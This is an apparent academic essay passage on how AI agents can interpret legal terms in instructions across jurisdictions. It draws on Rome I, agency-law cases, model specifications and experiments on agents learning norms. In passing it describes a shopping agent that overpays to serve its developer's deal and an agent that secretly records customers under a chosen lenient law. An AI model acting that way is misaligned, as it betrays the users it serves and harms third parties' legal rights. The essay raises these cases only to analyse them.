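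How a court classifies a rule can decide a case by itself. In *Leroux v Brown* (1852), an employer living in England had agreed orally in Calais to employ a man in France for more than a year. The contract was governed by French law and enforceable under it. But the Statute of Frauds barred lawsuits over oral contracts of that length, and the English court classified this as a rule of procedure. Courts always apply their own procedure, so the man lost. An English court today would probably classify the requirement as one of form, and the contract would then be valid under Rome I.

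For the second step, Rome I gives a connecting factor for each common type of contract. The following rules apply if the parties have not chosen a law.

| Contract | Governing law |
|---|---|
| Sale of goods | The country where the seller habitually resides |
| Services | The country where the service provider habitually resides |
| Lease of land or buildings | The country where the property is |
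| Private let of up to six months | The landlord's country, if the tenant is an individual who lives there too |
| Sale by auction | The country where the auction takes place, if there is one |
| Employment | The country where, or from which, the employee habitually works |
| Consumer's purchase from a business that operates in or targets the consumer's country | The country where the consumer habitually resides |

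For a company, habitual residence generally means the place of its central administration. For contracts not on the list, the court looks to the residence of the party that must carry out the "characteristic performance", usually the one that is not paying. A court can depart from most of these rules if the contract is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country.

The rules for consumers and employees come closest to following the law of the people affected. The rules for sales and services seem to be more about certainty. The provider's law governs a service even when the service goes wrong and badly affects the customer. A principal who wanted the agent to protect whoever its acts affect most would therefore need more than Rome I.

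On the fourth step, Article 9 lets an English court apply the UK's own overriding rules. The court may also give effect to the overriding rules of the country where the parties have to perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful. For example, an English court would enforce UK sanctions even if German law governed the contract, and it could take account of an export ban in the country a supplier had to ship the goods from. The public-policy exception also lets a court refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result offends the court's own fundamental principles.

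### One instruction, several laws

Different words in one instruction can fall under different laws. Suppose an English supplier tells its agent to "obtain a signed guarantee" from a company director in Munich for her company's debt to the supplier. Guarantees are not on Rome I's list of contract types. The director gives the promise that characterises the contract, so German law governs the guarantee.

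"Signed" is a question of form, and Article 11 is more generous. A contract between people in different countries is formally valid if it meets the requirements of any one of the following:

- the law that governs the contract
- the law of a country where either party, or that party's agent, is present when they make the contract
- the law of the country where either party habitually resides

The supplier is based in England, where a typed name at the end of an email can be enough to sign a guarantee. The director's typed name would probably bind her, even though the German law that governs the guarantee requires ink on paper. If a supplier in Hamburg had obtained the same email, the guarantee would be void. If a court treated the guarantor as a consumer, only the form rules of the guarantor's own country would apply.

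The agent has to find one s for "guarantee" and a set of them for "signed". The signing requirement is met if CountsAs(e, signed, s, t) holds for at least one s in the set. Lawyers call this splitting of a case between laws *dépeçage*.

A further law may govern whether a person has the capacity to make a contract. Under Article 13 of Rome I, if two people make a contract while in the same country, someone who is old enough under that country's law can use another country's age limit to get out of it only if the other side knew about the limit or was negligent in not knowing. A shop in England can therefore usually hold a 19-year-old tourist to a purchase even if adulthood begins at 21 in the tourist's country. An agent that sells online across a border doesn't get this protection, because the parties aren't in the same country. Rome I otherwise leaves the capacity of individuals to each country's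 own choice-of-law rules.

Rome I also does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal. If an English court regarded the software as an agent in the legal sense, it would need separate English rules to decide which law governs the agent's authority. The court would more likely treat the software as the company's own tool, so the question would not arise.

Instructions about crime do not fit this method at all, because a criminal court applies its own country's criminal law and two countries can claim jurisdiction over the same act. If an agent told to "record calls where lawful" records a call between California and Germany, the instruction may refer to the law of both places, and the agent would then have to comply with both.

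### Rome I and the £40,000 letter

Suppose the provider sues the English company in England, and the parties never chose a governing law. The provider claims that the company's failure to answer the confirmation letter bound it to a £40,000 contract.

Under Article 10(1) of Rome I, a court decides whether a contract exists by applying the law that would govern it if it were valid. The court assumes validity only to identify that law, so the reasoning is not circular even though there may be no contract.

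This would be a contract for services, so Article 4 selects the law of the provider's habitual residence. If the provider has its central administration in Germany and handled the deal from there, German law applies. The result could change if the provider made the deal through a London office, because that office's location would then count as its residence. The agent would therefore need to know which office it was dealing with, and an email address might not reveal this.

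The German rules on confirmation letters, described earlier, then determine whether the company's silence bound it. If the silence did not bind the company, the company needs no further defence.

If a contract exists under German law, the company can still invoke Article 10(2). To show that it did not consent, a party can rely on the law of its own residence if it would be unreasonable to judge the effect of its conduct under the law that would otherwise apply. Silence is the standard case, and the official report on the Rome Convention of 1980, which contained the same rule, lists its effect among the problems the rule was meant to solve. English law generally does not treat silence as acceptance, so the company would have a good chance of escaping the contract.

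The provider cannot use Article 10(2) to establish that the company consented, and the company cannot use it to avoid other consequences of a contract it agreed to, such as German rules on late payment.

A company would have a strong case that applying German law is unreasonable if it had never dealt with a German firm before, but a weak one if it regularly bought from Germany and had objected to such letters in the past.

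An AI agent makes this harder to judge. A clerk in England may never have heard of the German custom, but it very likely appeared in a language model's training data. The provider could argue that a company that negotiates through such a system cannot plead ignorance. The company could answer that its own consent is what matters, and that nobody there knew of the custom. The company's argument seems to fit the wording of Article 10(2) better, because the article refers to a party's own residence and conduct, but a court could reasonably consider what the company's system was able to find out.

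The following table shows what part each candidate on the list from Kolt and colleagues plays in this case.

| Candidate | Location | Part it plays under Rome I |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected: the provider | Germany | Selects the governing law, because the provider supplies the service |
| Person affected, deployer and user: the company | England | May allow the company to show that it did not consent |
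| Developer | An American state | None, because the developer is not a party |
| Servers | Ireland | None on consent; possibly some on form, if a court considered the software an "agent" present in Ireland |
| Place where the system operates | Unclear | None on consent |

On this view, the instruction not to commit the company refers mainly to German law, with English law as a possible defence. An agent trying to stay within the £10,000 limit should not rely on that defence. It could have objected to the letter the day it arrived, which would have prevented a contract by silence under either law.

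### Acts without a clear location

A common objection is that software does not act in any particular place. The English company's agent runs in Ireland, but its cloud provider could move it to Finland overnight. The letter arrived in a mailbox that staff can open from any country.

Most of the connecting factors in Rome I, which determine the law that governs a contract, depend on where people, companies and buildings are, so moving a server does not change them. Rule-makers faced a similar problem when merchants began to trade by letter and telegraph, because a contract made by post is not clearly made in either party's location.

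The facts about people can still be hard to obtain. Location data, which Kolt and colleagues suggest using, may show where a customer's device is, or only where their VPN server is. Neither establishes where the customer habitually resides. A German on holiday in Spain still habitually resides in Germany. An agent would do better to ask for an address or check a company register. This is harder when the other party is another AI agent that does not disclose whom it works for.

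The objection has more force outside contracts. If an agent publishes a file of personal details about people in twenty countries, the act may not have its effect in any single place. Choice-of-law rules may then select a different law for each person's claim, and "disclose only what you may lawfully disclose" would refer to twenty laws. The agent can still use the method to identify those laws, but not to reduce them to one.

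### Courts use different choice-of-law rules

Choice-of-law rules are part of national law and differ between jurisdictions. Many American states follow an approach that weighs several contacts, including where the parties negotiated, where they have to perform and where they do business. A court in one of those states could reach a different result from a court applying Rome I to the same facts. An agent therefore needs to choose a set of choice-of-law rules before it can choose a law, so it still seems to face the problem of deciding whose rules to follow.

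A court does not have this problem, because it applies the rules of its own country. An agent can stop the regress similarly, by working out which country's courts would most likely hear a dispute. Claimants usually sue a company where it is based, unless a contract specifies another court, so the English company would most likely be sued in England. A German court would instead apply the EU version of Rome I, whose Articles 4 and 10 are the same in all respects that matter here.

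If several courts could hear the case and their rules differ, the agent can work through the question under each court's rules. Often the outcome will be the same. If it differs and the sum is large, the agent has a good reason to ask its principal before acting.

This reply is workable, but it requires accepting that the governing law depends partly on where somebody will sue, so an agent cannot simply look it up. The view therefore needs an extra term in the index for the court. An objective that refers to "the applicable law" without specifying a court is still incomplete, although much less so than one that refers to no law at all.

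### The cost of finding out

An agent may take thousands of small actions a day, and few of them justify a legal inquiry. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that an agent would lose much of the efficiency that makes it worth using if it had to consult a human lawyer whenever it faced a legal question. The article responds that AI systems will be able to give good legal advice at their own speed.

The evidence it gives was already weak on recalling legal rules, and choosing between legal systems depends heavily on recall. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2 per cent of the time but recalled the right rule only 59.2 per cent of the time. Newer models are better, and Lawfare reports that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. But it also warns that many legal evaluations depend on the jurisdiction they cover.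 A high score on questions about American law is little evidence that a model would notice that a question falls under German law.

A stronger reply is that the effort can depend on the stakes. Suppose using the wrong law has a 1 per cent chance of losing the principal the full value of a deal. The expected loss is £400 on the £40,000 contract, which easily justifies a few minutes of research, but only 12 pence on a £12 order of printer paper. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise accept that an agent should sometimes act even though it may be breaking a law, at least if the law is minor.

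However, the same agent might place a million such orders, and an error in how it chooses the law would recur in all of them. At 12 pence per order, the expected loss is £120,000. It therefore makes sense to research the governing law for each type of transaction rather than for each order. A company can have a lawyer work out once which law governs its purchases of goods from French sellers, store the answer with the facts it depends on, and have the agent reopen the question only when one of those facts differs.

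## Following the rules the agent's principal chooses

A principal can avoid much of the research into governing law by naming a legal system in the instruction. The English company could have written: "Do not commit us to more than £10,000 without approval. Read 'commit' under English law." The agent would then interpret "commit" under English law, whatever law a court would apply to the deal. If the principal doesn't name a legal system, the agent's developer or deployer can supply a default.

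### Why the choice should be the principal's

An instruction normally means what the person giving it conveyed. If a manager in London asks an assistant from Chicago to book a room on the first floor, the assistant should look one flight of stairs up, although the first floor in Chicago is at street level. Similarly, a company that ties "commit" to English law has explained what it means by the word, so an agent that used the German meaning would not be following the company's instruction.

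The principal may also want something other than the legal effect of an act. Suppose an exporter's insurer pays out only on guarantees that count as signed under English law. The exporter would want its agent to obtain signatures that meet the English standard from every guarantor, including those whose guarantees fall under another country's law. The agent cannot learn this from choice-of-law rules, because the requirement comes from the insurance policy.

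Naming one system of rules also makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict. An engineer can test the agent against those rules before deployment, and an auditor can use them later. Without a named system, the same email to suppliers in thirty countries might have to be interpreted in thirty ways. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers specify jurisdictional rules in system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and combine them with regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law.

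Contract law already gives people a similar freedom. Under Article 3 of Rome I, the parties to a contract can choose the law that governs all or part of it, and can change their choice later. They need no link to the country whose law they choose, so a German and a Brazilian firm can choose English law. Since firms can do this even for contracts worth millions, it seems odd to deny a firm the same freedom over an instruction to its own software.

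Article 3 requires both parties to agree, so the analogy supports the principal's control over its own instruction, but not over its obligations to the other party.

### How agency law reads an unclear instruction

Agency law is the body of rules on people who act for others, and it has long dealt with incomplete instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this with the problem in computer science of an objective that leaves out some of what its author wants. They describe two parts of an agent's actual authority, which is the authority that comes from the principal:

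- **Express authority** covers what the principal told the agent to do.
- **Implied authority** covers what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task.

In their example, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. One service costs $95, and a less reliable one costs $75. The principal has not named a service, so the agent can reasonably choose the $95 one. If the agent spends $150, it has exceeded its authority and may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

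Instructions that set larger goals leave more unspecified. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He asks whether the agent may use any platform or must respect limits the user never mentioned.

Under the "reasonably understands" test, the principal's reading mostly prevails, but only as far as the principal made it apparent. A director who privately had Scottish law in mind cannot blame an agent for missing it. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar through agents in Mauritius, who shipped about 400 tons and planned to send the rest later. The merchant refused it, arguing that he had wanted the whole order in one ship. The House of Lords held that his letter was open to both readings and that he had to accept the one his agents had adopted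 in good faith.

In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English Court of Appeal said that an agent who sees an obvious ambiguity may have to ask the principal before acting, if time permits, especially given modern communications. An AI agent can send a question in seconds, so it will rarely have the excuse of the Mauritius agents, whose letters to Liverpool took weeks.

It is hard for the agent to notice when it needs to ask. "Five hundred tons" followed by a remark about finding a suitable ship is visibly unclear, but "do not accept" looks clear to anyone thinking of only one legal system. A designer could have the agent ask whenever the other party is in a different country and the sum is large.

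### When the other side's reading binds the principal

Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. An agent has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. The agent can then bind the principal even without actual authority.

In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one director run the business as if he were managing director, though it had never appointed him to that post. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held the company to the contract because the board had allowed him to appear to have a managing director's usual powers.

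An AI agent could bind its principal in the same way while following its instructions exactly. Suppose a company's website lists its agent as the contact for all purchasing. The company tells the agent never to accept an order above £10,000, and defines "accept" as issuing a numbered purchase order. The agent emails a supplier, "Confirmed at £40,000, please go ahead," but issues no purchase order. The agent has accepted nothing by the company's definition, but the supplier doesn't know that definition and has a clear confirmation from the company's listed contact. A court would probably hold the company to the deal.

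The private definition fails here for two reasons. The court reads the email as a reasonable supplier would, and it judges the agent's power to send the email by what the company showed to outsiders.

The result is the same if a court treats the software as the company's tool, because the email is then the company's own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely used summary of US law, treats computer programs this way.

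Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the passenger about C$650. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority, but the airline's internal rule again gave way to what a customer could reasonably believe.

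Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to specify the harms an AI agent should avoid and the goals it should meet. They advise against applying the law directly to software, because software does not respond to penalties as a person does. Software also cannot repay the extra $50 in the mailing example, so the principal bears the loss unless a contract shifts it to the developer.

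### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In May 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version, which included the rule "Comply with applicable laws". Under that rule, a model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity.

The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order adopted in September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. The same revision compared an agent to a consultant working within an agreed scope. The agent may take only the actions, and incur only the costs, that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which is close to actual authority in agency law.

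In March 2026, OpenAI explained the reason for such a ranking in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. An agent that replaced its principal's chosen law with one it considered fairer would depart from this approach.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first. Developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One purpose of the root rules is to prevent models from "violating applicable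 laws".

A developer therefore seems free to have a model read contract terms under English law, but not to have it break applicable law. Calling a law "applicable", though, presupposes that someone has already selected it. If the developer names English law and a user's request would be illegal only in Germany, the model cannot tell from the word "applicable" whether it should refuse.

The ranking also puts developers above users. If an American developer had defined "acceptance" in its system prompt under its own state's law, that definition could prevail over the English company's contrary instruction. The developer may also have its own interests. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A developer could similarly choose a legal system that serves its interests,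 such as one under which users' clicks bind them more easily. The argument for following the principal's choice depends on what the principal meant, so it supports a developer's choice only as a default that the principal can see and change.

The October revision added a default of following relevant social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also includes professional norms. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance too, reasoning that a response should suit the user's language, culture and preferences. But "relevant" has the same gap as "applicable". When an English company's agent writes to a customer in Osaka, English manners, Japanese manners and the habits of the trade could all be relevant.

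In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI also promised to be transparent when it significantly changes a model's behaviour "due to local laws". The promise covers products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Someone who deals with another company's agent built on the same model would have to rely on that company to disclose such changes.

A product's country setting may have nothing to do with what words mean. OpenAI lets some customers have their data processed in the United Arab Emirates. One model did not support this option, and the release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* explains that the restriction depends on where the model runs, not on where the user is. A customer who selects the Emirates has chosen where the computing happens, which is no evidence that the customer wants "accept" to have its Emirati meaning.

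Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). It calls a business that builds a product on Claude an "operator". Under the constitution, Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instruction if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for it, and an instruction to use English law would easily pass that test. Claude should also follow relevant laws and standards, as a good professional would. Operators cannot direct Claude to act illegally against users, for example by violating consumer protection law.

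Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This gives an agent a reason to notice local customs, but no method for choosing between two of them. The constitution's references to law, like OpenAI's "applicable laws", do not by themselves identify a country or a date.

Both documents describe intended behavior. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text. A developer who needs a particular legal system should therefore name it and test whether the agent follows it.

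### Choosing lenient rules at someone else's expense

A principal who can choose any legal system can pick whichever one suits it. Suppose a company in California tells its agent to record calls "where lawful" and to read "lawful" under New York law, which requires only one party's consent. The agent then secretly records customers in California. The recordings all satisfy the objective, but recording a confidential call this way is a crime in California. Riedl and Desai observe that the standard computer science model of an agent covers the agent and its user or programmer but leaves out third parties. An objective that only the principal defines also leaves out third parties, in this case the customers.

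Legislators faced this problem with contracts long ago and limited the parties' freedom to choose. The following limits apply under Rome I, Rome II (its companion regulation on harm outside contracts) and criminal law.

| Situation | Freedom to choose the law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract between two businesses | Any country's law | If everything else about the deal points to one country, that country's mandatory rules still apply |
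| Consumer's contract with a business that targets the consumer's country | Any country's law | The consumer keeps the mandatory protections of the law at home (Article 6) |
| Employment | Any country's law | The employee keeps the mandatory protections of the law that would apply without a choice, usually that of the place of work (Article 8) |
| Harm outside a contract | Businesses can agree beforehand, others only afterwards | The choice cannot prejudice third parties' rights |
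| Crime | None | |

A choice of law can give consumers and employees more protection than the law that would otherwise apply, but not less. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon EU* (2016), an Austrian consumer association challenged a standard term that applied Luxembourg law to Amazon's Austrian customers. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a term is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only Luxembourg law protects them. In *Gruber Logistics* (2021), lorry drivers with Romanian contracts claimed the Italian minimum wage, arguing that they habitually worked in Italy. The court held that minimum wage rules can be among the protections that a choice of Romanian law does not remove.

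These limits answer much of the objection, at least in law, but they leave two gaps. First, a shop with three employees is a business, so Article 6 doesn't protect it if a large customer insists on a foreign law. Second, courts apply the limits only after the fact, so a Californian customer may win damages for a secret recording, but the limits won't have stopped the agent from making it.

An agent's designer can close the second gap by copying the limits into the objective. The principal's chosen system would then define the instruction's words, with two exceptions. It would not apply where it would remove a protection that the affected person could not have signed away, or where that person never agreed to the choice and would lose a legal right. The California company could still require everyone's consent on calls from New York, where the law does not require it, but it could not drop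 the requirement in California.

OpenAI already restricts what a principal can authorise in one similar case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which a user asks the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The model finds that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. It may not invent a death, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

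### The £10,000 limit under English law

Suppose the English company did tell its agent to read "commit" under English law. Silence is generally not acceptance under that law, so the agent followed its instruction when it left the provider's letter unanswered. This answers the company's question about whether its agent did as it was told, and the developer can give the same answer if the company complains of a malfunction.

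If the company had not named a law, the agent's conduct would be harder to defend, because "commit" would then most reasonably refer to legal effect under whichever law governs the deal.

The company may owe £40,000 even if its instruction specifies English law. The provider took no part in that choice, so Article 3 does not apply, and a court would still start from German law under the default rule for services. The private instruction would also add little to the company's defence under Article 10(2) that it never consented.

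The company could have made its private choice binding on the provider too. The agent's first message could have proposed English law for any contract and stated that orders above £10,000 need a purchase order from a named manager. If the provider had agreed, a court would have used English law to decide whether silence formed a contract. The statement about purchase orders would also have made it hard for the provider to claim that it believed the agent had authority. If the provider had replied with a clause choosing German law, the outcome would have been less certain, because Rome I has no special rule for competing clauses and a court might have found that the parties had chosen neither law.

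A human agent also has to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know, such as a provider's claim to a £40,000 contract. Even if the company accepts that its agent was entitled not to answer the provider, it can still object that the agent told nobody on its staff about the letter.

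## Following the practice of the community the agent deals with

An agent can also take its rules from the practice of the people it deals with. A message then counts as an acceptance if people in that trade or community treat such messages as acceptances. The agent learns this from how they behave, so it doesn't need a statute or a definition from its principal.

### Why practice matters

In *Smith v Wilson* (1832), the tenant of a rabbit warren had promised to leave 10,000 rabbits behind at the end of the lease, and the landlord had promised to pay £60 per thousand. When they disagreed about the word "thousand", an English court allowed evidence that, by local custom, a thousand rabbits meant 1,200, so an outsider relying on the dictionary meaning would have got the number wrong.

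Many of the conventions an agent meets are unwritten. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a norm implicit if members of a community cannot state it as a standard rule but still agree about particular cases. One of its examples is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. There is probably a similar norm for how long a firm can leave a supplier's email unanswered without seeming rude. Surveys of everyday norms give national averages, which may not match the habits of one trade.

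Even where there is written law, it often refers courts to practice. Article 9 of the CISG, the UN sales convention, binds a buyer and a seller to any usage they have agreed to and any practice they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to a usage that meets two conditions:

1. The parties knew of the usage or ought to have known of it.
2. In international trade, parties to the same type of contract in that trade widely know the usage and regularly observe it.

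Section 346 of the German Commercial Code requires courts to consider merchants' customs when judging the effect of merchants' acts and omissions, including silence. An agent that ignored practice would therefore also get some of the law wrong.

People move between many communities without looking up the rules, but they do this well mostly in communities they have lived in for years. In an example that Leibo and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Peter Railton, an academic called Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas and phones a college friend there without hesitating. In Tokyo she would hesitate to call a former exchange student she knew, because she could not tell whether he would welcome the call or feel obliged to entertain her. A newly deployed agent is closer to Martha's position in Tokyo, although it has read far more about Japan than she has.

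### Appropriateness and normative competence

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define a behaviour as a norm among strangers if people conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. They call any expression of approval or disapproval, even a frown, a sanction.

They reject the search for a single standard of behaviour for all AI systems. In their view, much alignment research assumes that people share some deep objective that an AI system could discover and serve. They think societies hold together despite lasting disagreement, through norms, courts and legislatures that manage conflict. A model built to satisfy everyone would become a "lowest common denominator" that pleases nobody.

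They illustrate the alternative with two phone apps that run on the same model, one for tech support and one for writing comedy. A user who opens the comedy app accepts different rules about jokes, although the model is equally capable in both. In the notation used earlier, the user's choice of app helps set s. Leibo and colleagues want communities to be able to adjust their AI systems through approval and criticism, within limits that companies and governments set.

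A later paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), compares society to a quilt of many local norms. It answers the charge of relativism by arguing that, although norms vary, researchers can rigorously study how people learn them, adapt them and settle conflicts. This is a reasonable answer to whether different communities can live together, but it does not help an agent decide whose norms to follow when it deals with two communities at once.

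Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, gives enforcement a larger role. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, builds on a theory she developed with Barry Weingast. In this theory, a group is stable when its members punish roughly the same acts and therefore mostly avoid them. To agree on what to punish, members need a common way to classify acts as punishable or not.

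The classification can be informal, as when drivers honk at someone who won't let others merge. Many groups instead rely on a chief, a council of elders or a court, which the theory calls classification institutions. If everyone else criticises people according to the chief's announcements, nobody gains by criticising on some other basis.

Sarkar and colleagues use "normative competence" for the ability to recognise a group's norms and institutions, comply with them and help enforce them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a newer account of this ability by Hadfield and others, in which the agent has to detect a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and then change both its own behaviour and what it sanctions in others. An agent that could do this could learn a trade's rules even if they never appeared in its training data.

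### Finding the institution that others follow

An agent in cross-border trade may have several authorities to choose from, such as English law, German law and a trade association's code. Sarkar and colleagues tested a much simpler version of this choice in a simulated village called Skymeadow, where agents can harvest five kinds of fruit. In each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The residents follow a script, while a newcomer runs on GPT-4 and has been told only to "be a good citizen".

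The newcomer has an added component, the normative module, which helps it learn which chieftain the residents obey, if any:

1. The newcomer observes the chieftains' announcements, the residents' harvests and any criticism.
2. Its language model proposes possible actions, such as picking apples.
3. The model predicts whether the community would criticise each action, and whether each chieftain would.
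4. A learning rule called the Weighted Majority Algorithm gives each chieftain a weight, and lowers it when that chieftain's judgement differs from the community's.
5. The newcomer chooses an action, giving more weight to the chieftains who have matched the community best.

For example, suppose two chieftains start with a weight of 1 and each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight. If the residents obey the first and criticise anyone who obeys the second, then after four rounds the first still has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 1/16.

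In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, and the residents ignored the announcements. The newcomer still picked apples some of the time when it had only one resident to learn from, but it almost stopped when it had five. The same model without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even when nobody else did.

The second experiment had several chieftains, and all the residents obeyed the same one. With the module, the newcomer followed that chieftain in at least 90 per cent of its harvests in every condition. Without it, the newcomer often failed to settle on the right fruit. The researchers ran each condition three times and measured behaviour after it had settled, which took four to eight rounds.

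This shows that an agent can learn whom a group obeys, but learning this was easy in the village because the residents all recognized the same authority, and their criticism could name the chieftain whom the offender had disobeyed. A German supplier annoyed by an unanswered letter probably won't explain which custom it has in mind. What people say about a practice can also be misleading. In the paper's sample dialogue, the agents keep complaining that many residents are rushing to pick apples, in rounds when nearly all of them pick bananas.

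### Inferring a norm from behaviour

Many norms have no chieftain to announce them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed an agent that infers norms by watching others. It assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. It starts with a list of candidate norms and updates its belief in each one using Bayes' rule:

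P(N | B) = P(B | N) × P(N) / P(B)

P(N) is the agent's belief in norm N before it observes behaviour B, and P(B | N) is how likely that behaviour would be if the norm were in force. The agent estimates P(B | N) by working out what someone would do if they wanted to comply with N and otherwise get as much reward as possible. Behaviour that goes against a person's interests is therefore strong evidence of a norm. For example, someone who walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land is probably following a rule against taking them.

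The same method could be used to find out what silence means in a trade. Suppose an English company's agent considers two candidates:

- **Binding silence:** a firm that does not object to an inaccurate confirmation letter is bound by it.
- **Harmless silence:** failing to object has no effect.

The agent initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that silence binds a firm. It expects 90 per cent of firms that receive an inaccurate letter to object promptly if silence binds them, and 30 per cent to do so if it doesn't, since some firms would correct the letter anyway. It then sees three firms object and a fourth stay silent.

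| Evidence so far | Odds of binding to harmless silence | Probability of binding silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20% |
| Three firms object | 0.25 × (0.9 / 0.3)³ = 6.75 | 87% |
| A fourth firm stays silent | 6.75 × (0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.96 | 49% |

The result depends heavily on how often firms would object without the norm. If 80 per cent would correct such letters out of habit, the three objections would raise the probability of the norm only from 20 to 26 per cent. The agent would learn more by finding out what happened to the silent firm. If that firm paid the amount in the letter without complaint, or other firms criticised it for not paying, it would be much more likely that the community treats silence as binding.

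Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated orchard beside a river. A learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it got too dirty. The learner had to pick these out from 68 candidates. After 300 steps, it had accepted an average of 83 per cent of the real norms with at least 95 per cent confidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with earlier trial-and-error methods, which needed millions of steps.

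However, only 32 per cent of the rules that the learner accepted were among the five norms. Some of the errors were harmless. For example, a duty to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty implies a duty to clean it at 40 per cent. Others were real mistakes, such as the inference that nobody could move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The learner had never observed anyone doing so because the cleaners had kept the river from getting that dirty.

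The learner also largely missed a norm that was in force. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. A similar method could overlook a duty to pay invoices within 30 days in a trade where many firms pay late.

### How well current models learn by watching

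Li and colleagues tested newer models in simulated cafés and shops. They wrote 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so that models could not rely on norms they already knew. A newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm, while a red X marked anyone who broke it. They then held the newcomer's belief fixed and counted how often it completed new tasks without breaking the norm.

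| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure covers only 25 of the norms and overstates how well an average person would do. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is more useful, since it shows that the model could usually follow a norm once it knew it, but had trouble finding out what the norm was.

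The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw others make 173 such moves without punishment but kept the belief until it received a penalty itself. Learning from one's own violations is expensive in commerce, where the English company might have to pay £40,000 for its agent to learn one custom.

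*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that models also copy too much. In its experiment, a newcomer agent answered exam questions alongside two other agents, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they replied only "No response." A newcomer that only remembered earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rules. Adding a separate component for learning norms helped, but the newcomer then also copied the other agents' personal quirks. In one case it concluded that every message needed four markers, although the community enforced only one.

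The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave the other agents quirks that used up words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell sharply in nearly every version, and by more than half with the model that had done best before, although a sensible newcomer would have ignored the sonnets. Studies that Wynn and colleagues cite found that children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

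Li and colleagues got a better result in a smaller check. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit. The model still scored 100 per cent on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. But the check covered only norms it already handled well, and the red X showed exactly who had done wrong. Business is usually more like the debate, because a supplier that takes offence may stop replying without explaining why.

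### Several communities and different roles

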